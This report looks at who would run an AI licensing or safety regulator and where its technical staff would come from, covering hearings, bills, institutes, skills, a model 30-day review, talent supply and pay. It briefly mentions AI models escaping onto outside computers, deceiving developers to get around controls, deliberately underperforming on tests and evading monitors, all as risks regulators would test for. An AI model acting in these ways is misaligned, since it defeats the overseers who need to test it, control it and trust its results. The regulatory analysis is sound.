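# Who Would Run an AI Licensing or Safety Regime, and Where Its Technical Staff Would Come From

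## How did the question of who would run AI rules arise?

Under an AI licensing regime, a company needs official permission, which the authorities can withdraw, to develop or release certain AI models. A looser safety regime lets companies release models without permission but requires them to test the models, report what they find and answer for failures. Both mainly target frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the frontier developers that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Both also need officials with the skills to check what these developers tell them, and most people with those skills work for the developers.

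The staffing question came up in the US Senate on 16 May 2023, half as a joke. A Judiciary subcommittee was hearing from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Christina Montgomery of IBM, and Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each of them for two or three reforms they would make as king or queen for a day. *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush transcript of the hearing, records that Altman would form a new agency to license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, with the power to take the licence away. The agency would hold models to safety standards, including specific tests that a model must pass before release, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

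Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer those rules. Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy asked whether other people would be qualified, and Altman said, "We'd be happy to send you recommendations for people out there." The rush transcript prints that last sentence under Kennedy's name, but it answers Kennedy's own question and is evidently Altman's. Kennedy moved on to how much money Altman made, and then the next senator took over. Altman's offer raised a conflict of interest, because he headed a company that would need a licence and was offering to suggest who might issue it.

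The witnesses disagreed about whether there should be an agency at all. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where a commission licenses every plant, and Altman was enthusiastic. Marcus preferred the model of the Food and Drug Administration, in which a company must show that a product's benefits outweigh its harms and scientifically qualified outsiders review the case. Montgomery wanted to build on existing regulators, each dealing with AI in its own field. Senator Christopher Coons objected that those regulators were short of money and legal powers. The choice affects staffing because a new agency would have to recruit from nothing, while Montgomery's approach would require some technical staff at many regulators at once.

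### What the officials would have to do

A regime must first define who falls under its rules. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model. Altman preferred a threshold based on capability, such as whether a model could help create new biological agents, but admitted that this would be harder. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that a bipartisan group of House members introduced in July 2026, uses a computing threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that the official in charge could raise this threshold but not lower it. A computing threshold is fairly easy to administer, while a capability threshold requires somebody to test a model to find out whether the rules apply to it.

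Under the FRONTIER Act, the regulator would also receive developers' safety frameworks (documents on how they manage catastrophic risks), a transparency report for each new model, and incident reports. If a developer blacked out parts of a public document, the government would get the full version. The information is useful only if someone in the office can read it critically.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities. A regulator can run evaluations itself, check the company's own, or rely on outsiders. The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on outsiders. The government would license "independent verification organizations" to assess developers, and these would be the only licences under the Act. Models would not need one.

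After testing, whoever runs a licensing regime grants or refuses permission, perhaps with conditions. The nearest equivalent in the FRONTIER Act is an emergency order, which the Secretary of Commerce could use to suspend or restrict a model, even one that a developer uses only internally.

Monitoring continues after release because models change and people find new uses for them. Marcus wanted an agency that could recall products. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports, as well as a new transparency report after any "substantial modification" of a model. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from Representative Trahan's office, lists what counts as a critical safety incident: theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that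 shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A lawyer could probably recognise theft, but whether a model deceived anyone is a research question that people in the field dispute.

When something goes wrong, the regulator investigates by demanding records and questioning staff. It may then fine the company or revoke its licence. Companies can usually challenge these penalties in court, where the regulator's technical case has to hold up against the company's own experts.

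### Regulators and testing institutes

A testing institute lacks a regulator's legal powers to demand documents, forbid a release or impose a fine. It tests what companies agree to hand over, and nobody has to act on its findings. In the Seoul Statement of Intent, a 2024 agreement among governments, AI safety institutes have a narrow job, which LawAI, a legal research group, describes as research, testing and guidance. These institutes may become regulators, as people often assume they will, but that would take legislation.

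The Commerce Department created the American institute, CAISSI, in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026). It was called CAISI from 2025 until autumn 2026. CAISSI cannot stop a model's release. It tests models before release only with the developer's consent, as Loesel explains in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (2026).

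Britain's equivalent, UK AISI, also began in November 2023 as an AI Safety Institute, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models and does research, but has no regulatory powers.

The EU AI Office is the only regulator of the three bodies. The European Commission set it up in 2024 as part of its own civil service, and it enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, evaluate their models, order a model off the market and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

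### American rules in December 2026

The United States has no licensing law for AI. Within hours of starting his second term in January 2025, Donald Trump rescinded a Biden-era order that required frontier developers to share safety test results with the government. Loesel describes the following months as hands-off.

That changed after April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. It asks developers to give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The scheme is voluntary, and one clause rules out reading that part of the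 order as authority for mandatory licensing.

The order divides the work among several agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), the electronic intelligence service, administers classified benchmarks, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026) lists the bodies that share the task of deciding which models are covered as the Treasury, the NSA, the federal cybersecurity agency, the White House's cyber and science offices, and the national standards institute. The benchmarks measure cyber capabilities, and the NSA already employs specialists in them. The order also told the federal personnel office to widen its hiring routes for cybersecurity staff by August. A regime that covered biological risks or loss of control would need staff with different expertise.

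On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos and to Fable, a related model that was publicly available. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, describes a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. In practice everyone lost access, and the models did not become available again until 1 July. On 26 June OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners and said the government had asked it to limit the release. According to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration cleared a broad launch about two weeks later.

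*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an October article in the legal publication Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner also wrote the piece for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, so both pieces give one person's view. The label also has support on the other side of politics. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) used nearly the same words in June, and its author had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order.

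The label seems to fit what companies now do, since OpenAI held back a product until officials agreed to its release. But most stages of an actual licensing regime are missing or not public, and nobody has published criteria or an appeal procedure. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* describes the June action as an arbitrary decision made after the fact, with no formal testing process or agreed thresholds. It suggests but doesn't establish that the motive was the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Outsiders can't tell whether it was without published reasons.

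The framework for pre-release access is just as opaque. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that an NSA-led group was assigned to design it. The administration reportedly finished it in early August but had still not published it in mid-October. Conner's list of open questions included which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question would matter a good deal to UK AISI.

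Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (2026) describes all this as part of a wider habit of governing by executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking. A mandatory licensing system would need a basis in statute, which would probably require a new law.

### Proposals for a new agency

Those who have called for a new federal agency include Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, and Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. In September, Sunstein's *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026) offered sixteen short design notes, which he described as preliminary and tentative.

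Sunstein would give the commission five members and a chair, because he thinks a group deliberates better than a single head. He thinks it should in principle be independent of the president, but doubts that Congress can still arrange this, since the Supreme Court has recently rejected most independent agencies. He suggests that a president might publicly promise not to remove members without cause, but nobody could enforce that promise. He would let the commission investigate, demand regular reports from companies, make rules, impose civil penalties and issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. He is undecided about whether AI companies should pay for the commission and whether it should license anything. Licensing was central to Altman's 2023 proposal.

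The notes don't cover who would work for the commission, what it would pay them or where it would find them. Yet one note suggests a report on risks and dangers within 90 days of the commission's creation, which would require technical staff almost from the start.

The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, though there it looks more like a choice. Nearly all the work would fall to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to write rules on minimum requirements for safety frameworks, the licensing of verification organisations, and when a changed model needs a new report. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the bill creates this office only through a line in its definitions. The bill as introduced authorises no money for the office and gives it no special hiring powers. An earlier draft gave similar duties to CAISSI, with $100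 million a year for three years and permission to pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. In the essay's view, CAISSI, already short of staff, probably would not have coped well either, but a new office would probably do worse against the same deadline. That forecast is one writer's opinion, but the missing provisions can be confirmed from the bill's text, and later amendments could restore them.

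There is little time left for that in the current Congress. LegiScan's legislative tracker entry, *FRONTIER Act* (2026), lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no action after the bill's referral to committee on 23 July. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that dozens of other AI bills were before the two chambers by September. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress sits in January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

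Democrats will then control both houses, and so far they have talked as much about committees as about agencies. Keith's *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (2026) reported the New Mexico senator's proposal in September. On 19 November, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) released a letter that also asked party leaders to consider a select committee, as well as a "robust third-party evaluation ecosystem" and a possible ban on AI systems that improve themselves. The next day, the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats were still debating the best route. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Senator Elissa Slotkin wants a joint committee of both houses, modeled on the one that oversaw atomic energy from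 1946. In the House, two Democrats and a Republican are launching a caucus on AI safety and innovation. A committee can draft a law and question the officials who carry it out, but an agency would still have to do the testing and licensing.

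## What would the staff of an AI regulator need to be able to do?

Testing and licensing models involves several different jobs, and few people can do more than one or two of them well. Public bodies already doing part of this work describe the jobs in their recruitment notices. The fullest description is in the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for about 40 contract staff to help enforce the AI Act during 2027, if the budget allows. The Commission wants technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. It lists ten kinds of technology specialist, including safety researchers, auditors, forecasters and people who understand the chips and data centres that AI runs on.

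Recruitment notices describe the staff an agency hopes to hire. The EU AI Office has had its enforcement powers only since August, so it may still find that it needs different people. But the British and American notices describe much the same people.

### Setting thresholds and testing models

Staff would need to keep the threshold for the rules up to date. Under the AI Act, a model falls under the strictest rules for general-purpose models if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, unless the developer can show that it shouldn't. In July 2025, the experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's code of practice for these models warned that this threshold was going out of date. In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they explained that they had written the chapter for 5 to 15 companies, but estimates suggested that hundreds of models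 would cross the threshold within a few years.

To move a computing-power threshold sensibly, an official has to know how much computing power companies will probably use next year, how a model's abilities grow with it, and how far a company can improve a model without using more. This takes a forecaster who knows how companies train models. UK AISI has recruited for this work. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* lists a post that calls for knowledge of frontier training, evaluations and scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance has been observed to vary with the resources that go into it. Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher who used to work at DeepMind, makes a similar point about thresholds in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The European Commission's drafting chairs complained that following the frontier was nobody's job at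 the EU AI Office, because its staff always had an urgent deadline to meet. The 2026 recruitment call does include forecasters.

To design an evaluation, staff must turn a vague worry, such as whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus, into tasks that a tester can score. In that example, they need someone who knows viruses. UK AISI's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, a post that closed to applicants in September 2026, requires a doctorate in virology or a related field, or equivalent experience. The virologist must be able to tell when a model's answer is scientifically meaningful and when it only sounds plausible, but need not be a machine-learning researcher. The rest of the team includes machine-learning researchers, software engineers, bacteriologists and behavioural scientists.

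In cybersecurity, too, the specialist works on the beginning and end of a test, and other people run it in between. Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* describes another UK AISI post, in which the researcher writes "capture the flag" challenges. In these, a model has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. The researcher also advises the machine-learning scientists on what the results mean.

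An evaluation scientist makes sure that a test measures what it is supposed to measure. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), this includes using large enough samples, repeating runs under different conditions, and checking that the model did not see the answers in training. The scientist also has to guard against models that deliberately underperform and testers who don't try hard enough. If a determined criminal would give the model better tools than the tester did, a low score is little evidence that the model is safe. Under the Code, testers should therefore be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the people who might misuse it.

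Staff need engineering skills to run the test. They have to connect the model to its tools, manage the computing power and read the logs when a score looks odd. A dangerous model can look harmless because of a software bug or because it refuses to answer. The job notice for CAISI's frontier assessment team, from its parent body the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asks for at least a year of specialised, fairly senior experience in machine learning or software engineering.

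### Checking a company's claims

A regulator can't test everything itself, so its staff would spend much of their time reading what companies submit. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reports that developers send to the EU AI Office are close to this, since they have to give reasons for going ahead with a model. An auditor should read these documents to check whether the company did what it says it did. A safety researcher should read them too, because a good auditor could still miss that the measures wouldn't work, for instance that a monitoring system wouldn't catch a model that was trying to avoid it.

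*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of frontier developers, recommends that auditors examine the whole organisation as well as the model, including its internal use of models, its information security and how it makes decisions about safety. Doing this well requires knowing how to interview managers and compare their answers with the records, which machine-learning research doesn't teach.

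Staff would also need to check whether somebody could steal a model, which is a different task from evaluating what the model could do to other people's computers. Under the European Commission's Code, developers should keep a register of every copy of an unreleased model's weights, encrypt the weights, limit who can enter the data centre and guard against their own employees. The Code describes outside attackers roughly as capable as ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. To judge a defence against such a group, the regulator needs someone who has attacked or defended systems at that level.

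After an incident, an investigator has to secure the logs before anyone changes them, question the staff and reconstruct what happened. The EU AI Office plans to give this work to case teams that mix technical and legal staff, sometimes jointly with national authorities. Its paralegals will organise the evidence and keep track of deadlines. A missed deadline or a gap in the file could lose the office a case against a company with good lawyers.

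If a company challenges a decision in court, the regulator's own lawyers have to defend both the decision and the way officials reached it. For one legal post, the European Commission's *Make a difference* (2026) specifies two or three years' work in digital, competition or product safety law, including hands-on experience of audits, investigations or compliance. Lawyers can't explain to a judge why a test was valid, so the scientist who ran it has to, using records good enough for an opposing expert to repeat the work. Technical staff therefore have to keep those records from the first day, before anyone knows whether there will be a case.

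Staff would also need to be able to write rules and guidelines. In a NIST notice, CAISI's partnerships team advertised for a computer scientist who could develop technical guidelines, negotiate technical issues and work with standards organisations.

An AI regulator also needs managers. UK AISI's *Deputy Director, Talent & Operations*, a job advertisement from spring 2026, describes a post covering recruitment, finance, buildings, computing power and security for about 250 staff. The holder should be comfortable with both Treasury procedures and research engineers.

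When Senator Kennedy asked Altman whether other people would be qualified to run the rules, he seems to have had individuals in mind. The recruitment notices suggest that no one person would be qualified. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, last updated in September 2026, lists six teams, none of which was hiring: agent security, applied systems, chemistry and biology, cyber, frontier assessment, and partnerships. None of the teams investigates companies or prepares court cases, which makes sense because CAISSI cannot compel anyone to do anything. If Congress turned CAISSI into a regulator, it would need staff for both.

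### An illustrative 30-day review

Suppose a regulator has 30 days to review one frontier model, the longest period that Trump's June order asks developers to allow. That is about 21 working days. Under the European Commission's Code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations alone, including the time to adapt, run and analyse them. Testing would therefore leave almost no spare time, and the regulator's other specialists would have to do their work while the tests were under way.

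The figures below are illustrative assumptions and don't come from any agency's plan. They are for a case in which the regulator already has working tests for cyber, chemical and biological risks and for loss of control, the company provides the model and its safety case on the first day, and everyone has the necessary security clearance.

| Role | People | Working days needed | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
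| Review lead (manager) | 1 | 1–21 | 21 |
| Case officer (records and deadlines) | 1 | 1–21 | 21 |
| Machine-learning engineers | 3 | 1–18 | 54 |
| Evaluation scientists | 2 | 1–20 | 40 |
| Cyber specialists | 2 | 3–14 | 24 |
| Biologist and chemist | 2 | 3–5 and 10–16 | 20 |
| Information security specialist | 1 | 1–10 | 10 |
| Auditor and safety researcher | 2 | 1–4 and 12–21 | 28 |
| Inspector | 1 | 6–11 | 6 |
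| Lawyer | 1 | 1–2 and 16–21 | 8 |
| Total | 16 | | 232 |

In the first two days the lawyer settles the terms of access while the engineers get the model running, ideally in a version with few safety restrictions. The auditor and the safety researcher read the safety case straight away, because the rest of the team needs to know which of its claims to test. The biologist and the chemist choose their tasks on days 3 to 5, leave, and come back on day 10 to read what the model produced. Meanwhile the inspector interviews the company's staff. The lawyer returns by day 16, because a refusal or a condition needs reasons that would survive a challenge. The team spends the last few days arguing about what the results mean and writing the decision.

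The 232 person-days equal about 11 people working full time for the whole period. Engineers and evaluation scientists account for about two-fifths of those days, so a team of only AI researchers would leave most of the work undone. The mix of staff depends on the rules. A purely cyber review, like the one under Trump's order, could do without the biologist and the chemist, for example.

Sharing specialists between reviews would reduce the number of staff needed. If ten companies each released two such models a year, the regulator would need 4,640 person-days, or about 21 full-time staff at 220 working days each. But companies won't space out their releases to suit the regulator. If two models arrived in the same week, the regulator would need two biologists at the same time, or one of the companies would have to wait longer.

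The assumption about existing tests matters most. If the model had a new kind of ability, the scientists might need months to design a test for it. Even with well-established methods, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally aims to review a standard application for a new drug in ten months, after a 60-day filing period.

### Should an expert or an administrator run the agency?

Some would give the top job to a technical expert. An expert can settle arguments between specialists, is harder for a company to mislead and may recruit other experts more easily. The case for an experienced administrator is that the head of an agency spends much of their time on budgets, hiring, legislators and lawsuits. Few leading AI researchers have done that work, and many of them come from the companies the agency would regulate. An administrator could rely on technical deputies for the science.

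CAISI has had both an AI researcher and a science administrator as director in 2026, but neither stayed long enough to show much about which background suits the job. Collin Burns, a researcher from Anthropic, served for a few days in April before the White House had him removed over his connection to the company. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts in naval research and at a technology non-profit, according to MeriTalk's *Trump administration taps Chris Fall to lead CAISI*. Fall resigned after three months. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes a Commerce Department official as saying the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who heads NIST, also became CAISI's acting director.

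In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI still had no permanent head and that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. Whoever becomes its permanent head may therefore have less say over the centre than the position suggests.

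An administrator can sensibly lead a regulator with the help of technical deputies, but only if those deputy posts are filled. UK AISI has a director and a chief technology officer, and its *Careers* page also names a chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and a research director, Yarin Gal. The EU AI Office wanted a similar arrangement. The Future of Life Institute's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024) described a post for someone with at least 15 years' professional experience, who would focus on testing models. Euronews (2025) reported that recruitment was still under way in May 2025, and Transformer reported that autumn that the office had filled neither this post nor that of head of its safety unit.

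Most older safety regulators separate political leadership from technical review. The president appoints the five commissioners of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, subject to Senate approval. They vote on rules, policy and some major licences, while career engineers do the safety reviews and inspectors work at the plants. A standing committee of outside experts advises on reactor safety.

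The FDA has a single commissioner, whom the president also appoints with the Senate's approval. Most commissioners have been doctors, though the law doesn't require it. A review team of doctors, statisticians, chemists and pharmacologists examines each drug application, and a senior official in the drug centre, not normally the commissioner, signs the decision. The review team is close to the one in the 30-day example, except that the FDA has many such teams, whose members have worked together for years.

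Aviation comes closest to requiring an expert at the top. By law, the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must have experience in a field directly related to aviation. In 2023 Phillip Washington, who ran Denver's airport, withdrew as the nominee after senators objected that he had too little aviation experience. The next nominee, Michael Whitaker, had been the agency's deputy head. But even at the FAA, career engineers and inspectors do the detailed checking, and they delegate part of it to manufacturers' employees.

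Technical knowledge doesn't guarantee good management. Gregory Jaczko, a physicist, chaired the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until 2012. The other four commissioners, from both parties, had complained to the White House about how he treated colleagues and staff. He disputed their complaints.

An administrator can also get the science wrong, or ignore it. In 2011 the FDA's reviewers and its commissioner, Margaret Hamburg, concluded that a morning-after pill was safe to sell without prescription to girls of any age. Kathleen Sebelius, the health secretary and a former state governor, overruled them. In 2013 a federal judge threw out the age restrictions. The reviewers' written findings mattered because the court could read what the specialists had concluded before a politician overruled them.

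On this evidence, an administrator with strong technical deputies looks like the better choice, provided that the deputies sign the technical findings and the head must give written reasons for overruling them. One serious objection is that a new AI agency would lack the large career staff and settled methods that a non-expert at the FDA can rely on. In its first few years, somebody senior would have to build the methods and choose the first reviewers, and an administrator might not know whom to believe. That seems a good reason to appoint the chief scientist before almost anyone else, but a weaker reason to make that person the head.

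### Why no credential settles who is qualified

A regulator can't choose these people by asking for a certificate, as hospitals do with doctors, because none exists for testing frontier models and it isn't clear what one would certify. Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy argue in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, July 2026) that there is no settled science of assessing these models. Standard tests stop being useful once every leading model scores near the top. Published results often leave out how uncertain they are, and a model's own certification can go out of date when the model changes. Nguyen was the NSA's chief AI officer, and Tabassi was NIST's chief AI adviser.

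Car safety shows the difference. Staff at the US highway safety agency crash cars with dummies inside into walls and publish the measurements, according to ABC News. People may argue about the limits, but they broadly agree on how to do the test, so a new inspector can learn the method and show that they have learned it.

The lack of agreement is visible in CAISI's own recruitment. The notice for NIST's *Biologist, Lead for Large Language Model Chemical-Biological Security Evaluations* requires transcripts and either a relevant degree or a combination of coursework and experience. NIST does not count education at all for the frontier assessment post. For the standards post, it accepts a doctorate or three years of graduate study in place of experience. Federal job categories explain part of this variation.

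The European Commission's Code is also flexible about qualifications. A member of an evaluation team might have a doctorate or equivalent research experience, have developed a recognised test, or have worked for three years in a relevant field. If the field is too new for that, similar experience in another field is enough. The Code also calls for developers to use independent evaluators for most new models, but a developer that searched early and found nobody qualified may go ahead without them if it allows for the extra uncertainty.

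Several groups are trying to create credentials. The furthest along is ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard that sets out the competence required of auditors of AI management systems. BSI, the British standards body, helped to develop it and warned in 2025 of a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Hundreds of British firms offer AI assurance, and many of them also develop AI. BSI sells certification, so it benefits if the standard succeeds, but its worry seems reasonable. Management-system audits cover how a company organises its work, so meeting the standard would not show that an auditor can tell whether a model is hiding its abilities.

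The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) considers how AI assurance might become a profession and examines how doctors and lawyers keep their skills and accreditation current. It also notes that regulation has created some of the demand for assurance, which suggests that a profession may not develop far without regulation. Shea Brown, who writes for the audit firm BABL AI, lists other efforts in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026), including a British government roadmap with pilot projects and an International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* describes the field as growing but still young.

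For frontier models, *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a scale of assurance levels to show how much a given audit can prove. It recommends the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier AI and the next as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. According to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026), the paper came out with the launch of AVERI, a new institute that campaigns for such audits. Altiorem's *Frontier AI auditing*, a summary of the paper, adds that it calls for accreditation of auditors and an "auditor of auditors". The model for the latter is the American board that inspects the accountants of listed companies. These are all proposals, and an accreditation body would still need to find examiners who know more than the auditors they assess.

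Until that changes, agencies have to judge people by their work. UK AISI typically gives technical applicants a take-home coding test and then several interviews. Applicants for its virology post do an exercise in their own subject and then discuss it with a specialist already on staff. A new agency would have no such specialist and would have to borrow one to make its first appointments.

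## How many such people are there, and what do they cost?

Nobody has counted the people who could test frontier models for a government. Existing estimates cover related groups, such as full-time safety researchers or the technical staff of AI companies, and range from under 150 to about 5,000 people.

About 600 people worldwide worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. That figure is the sum of rough staff numbers for 67 organisations, taken from their team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research. The total had been growing by about a fifth a year, so it may now be above 700. The estimate probably misses people at the big companies who spend only part of their time on safety.

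Some of these people already work for frontier developers. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the companies' safety staff might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred at most. A regulator that hired fifty of them would noticeably weaken the safety work it was supposed to check.

The figure of 5,000 covers all researchers at the top AI companies and comes from a proposed treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The estimate starts from published lists of contributors, such as the 1,135 people named in Google's report on its Gemini 1.5 model, but Anthropic and xAI publish too little to count, so much of the total is a guess. The lowest figure, also in that document, is from David Luan, then head of Amazon's AGI research lab, who said in 2025 that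 he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. A regulator doesn't need people of that calibre to run a test, though it might need one or two to understand what the rest of them are doing.

Most people in the field are new to it. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which classified papers at major AI conferences, found 34 on safety in 2020, 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025. These figures don't show how many people work in the field, because most papers have several authors and many authors write several papers. But newcomers must account for much of the eightfold growth between 2023 and 2025.

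That fits what employers report. MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the main shortage was of senior people who could supervise juniors. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of the evidence up to April, also finds that senior people are scarce but describes many of the available sources as outdated or unreliable.

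IT consultancies may be another source of capable machine-learning researchers, outside the AI companies. Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026), in *How much technical talent is there?*, found 403 such firms offering machine-learning services, with about 3.3 million employees, and scored staff CVs from LinkedIn using keyword filters and language models. Their central estimate was 1,121 capable researchers, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165.

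Even that wide interval may understate the uncertainty. When the team tested the method on 585 CVs that two people had rated by hand, it wrongly accepted about 7 per cent of the unqualified ones. Across 3.3 million employees, that would be more than 200,000 mistakes, so the result depends heavily on assumptions about how rare such researchers are. The method also counted nine machine-learning researchers among Anthropic's 2,000 staff, which the team itself calls implausible.

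The team's practical trial is better evidence. Eight firms spent three days programming a way to remove selected knowledge from a model. Three did very well, and two more earned a conditional recommendation. Two firms worked free, and the rest charged $45 to $350 an hour. But even highly competent firms wanted an outside senior researcher to set the direction, and senior researchers are in the shortest supply.

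### New PhDs and who may hire them

Few new specialists go straight into government. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses the Taulbee survey of North American computing departments. Of the new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada in 2024, 288 went into industry, 145 into academia and nine into government. Industry's share was 63 or 65 per cent, depending on whether the total includes graduates who were unemployed, self-employed or doing something else. It was 77 per cent in 2022. All the growth since then has gone to universities, so they might be a better place for a regulator to recruit than talk of a brain drain suggests.

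Most federal civil service jobs in the United States are open only to citizens, which rules out about half the remaining candidates. According to Stanford HAI, 55 per cent of those who earned PhDs in AI software subjects at American universities in 2024 were not US residents. The other 45 per cent include permanent residents, so the share of citizens is lower. If the same proportions held for the PhDs in the Taulbee survey, at most about 200 a year could take an ordinary federal job. The government has been revoking student visas, which will probably reduce the number of foreign graduates without adding American ones.

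The EU AI Office can hire only EU citizens. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that very few AI specialists have European nationality, and that the most sought-after often move to the United States or to cities such as London and Paris. The UK's AI Security Institute can hire people of almost any nationality for technical posts and sponsor their visas. But under its guidance, candidates for posts that need vetting should have at least two years' recent residence in Britain for the lower levels of clearance, and usually ten for the highest. An expert who has just moved to Britain could therefore test a model but might have to wait years to see intelligence on who wants to misuse it.

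In the United States, a security clearance normally requires citizenship and often takes months. This matters particularly for Trump's June order because the NSA's benchmarks are classified.

### What they earn

*Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, compares federal pay with pay at AI companies. The General Schedule, the pay scale for most federal professionals, had a maximum of $195,200 in 2025. Bonuses could raise an employee's total pay to $250,600, the salary of a cabinet secretary, and only a special exemption called critical position pay allows more. The 2026 scales are about 1 per cent higher.

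Even non-profits pay more than the federal government, where an employee can normally earn at most about $250,000. One copy of the advertisement for *Member of Technical Staff* (2026) at METR, an independent evaluator, gives a pay range of $285,548 to $503,116. METR's *Member of Technical Staff* listing for research gives a base salary of $250,000 to $450,000, with much more possible for exceptional researchers.

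The Stack's *Britain wants Talent* recorded the pay in UK AISI's first job advertisements, in late 2023. One 2023 post offered a civil service base salary of £54,710 plus a "technical talent allowance" of up to £80,290. These figures are old, but the institute still structures pay this way.

| Employer | Annual pay | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | $55,000–$120,000, lightly taxed | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |
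| UK AISI | £85,000–£135,000 (about $114,000–$181,000) | Late 2023 | The Stack |
| US General Schedule | Up to $195,200 | 2025 scale | Mahmood |
| US Executive Schedule | Up to $250,600 | 2025 scale | Mahmood |
| METR, research posts | $250,000–$450,000 base | 2026 | METR |
| AI companies, median software engineer | Over $500,000 | March 2026 | Mahmood |
| Frontier developers, technical staff | Often over $1 million, including equity | Autumn 2025 | Transformer |

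The dollar figures for UK AISI use the October 2026 exchange rate. The comparison with frontier developers makes government pay look slightly worse than it is, because much of a company package is shares that could fall in value. But a recruit may have to sell those shares to take a government job, which can cost them more than the lost salary.

### What CAISSI's budget would buy

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News. A specialist paid the General Schedule maximum of $195,200 would cost about $300,000 a year, assuming that benefits and payroll taxes add a third to the salary and that an office, equipment, travel and vetting add $40,000. At that rate, CAISSI could employ 33 specialists if it spent money on nothing else, or 22 if a third of its budget went on computing power, contractors and managers.

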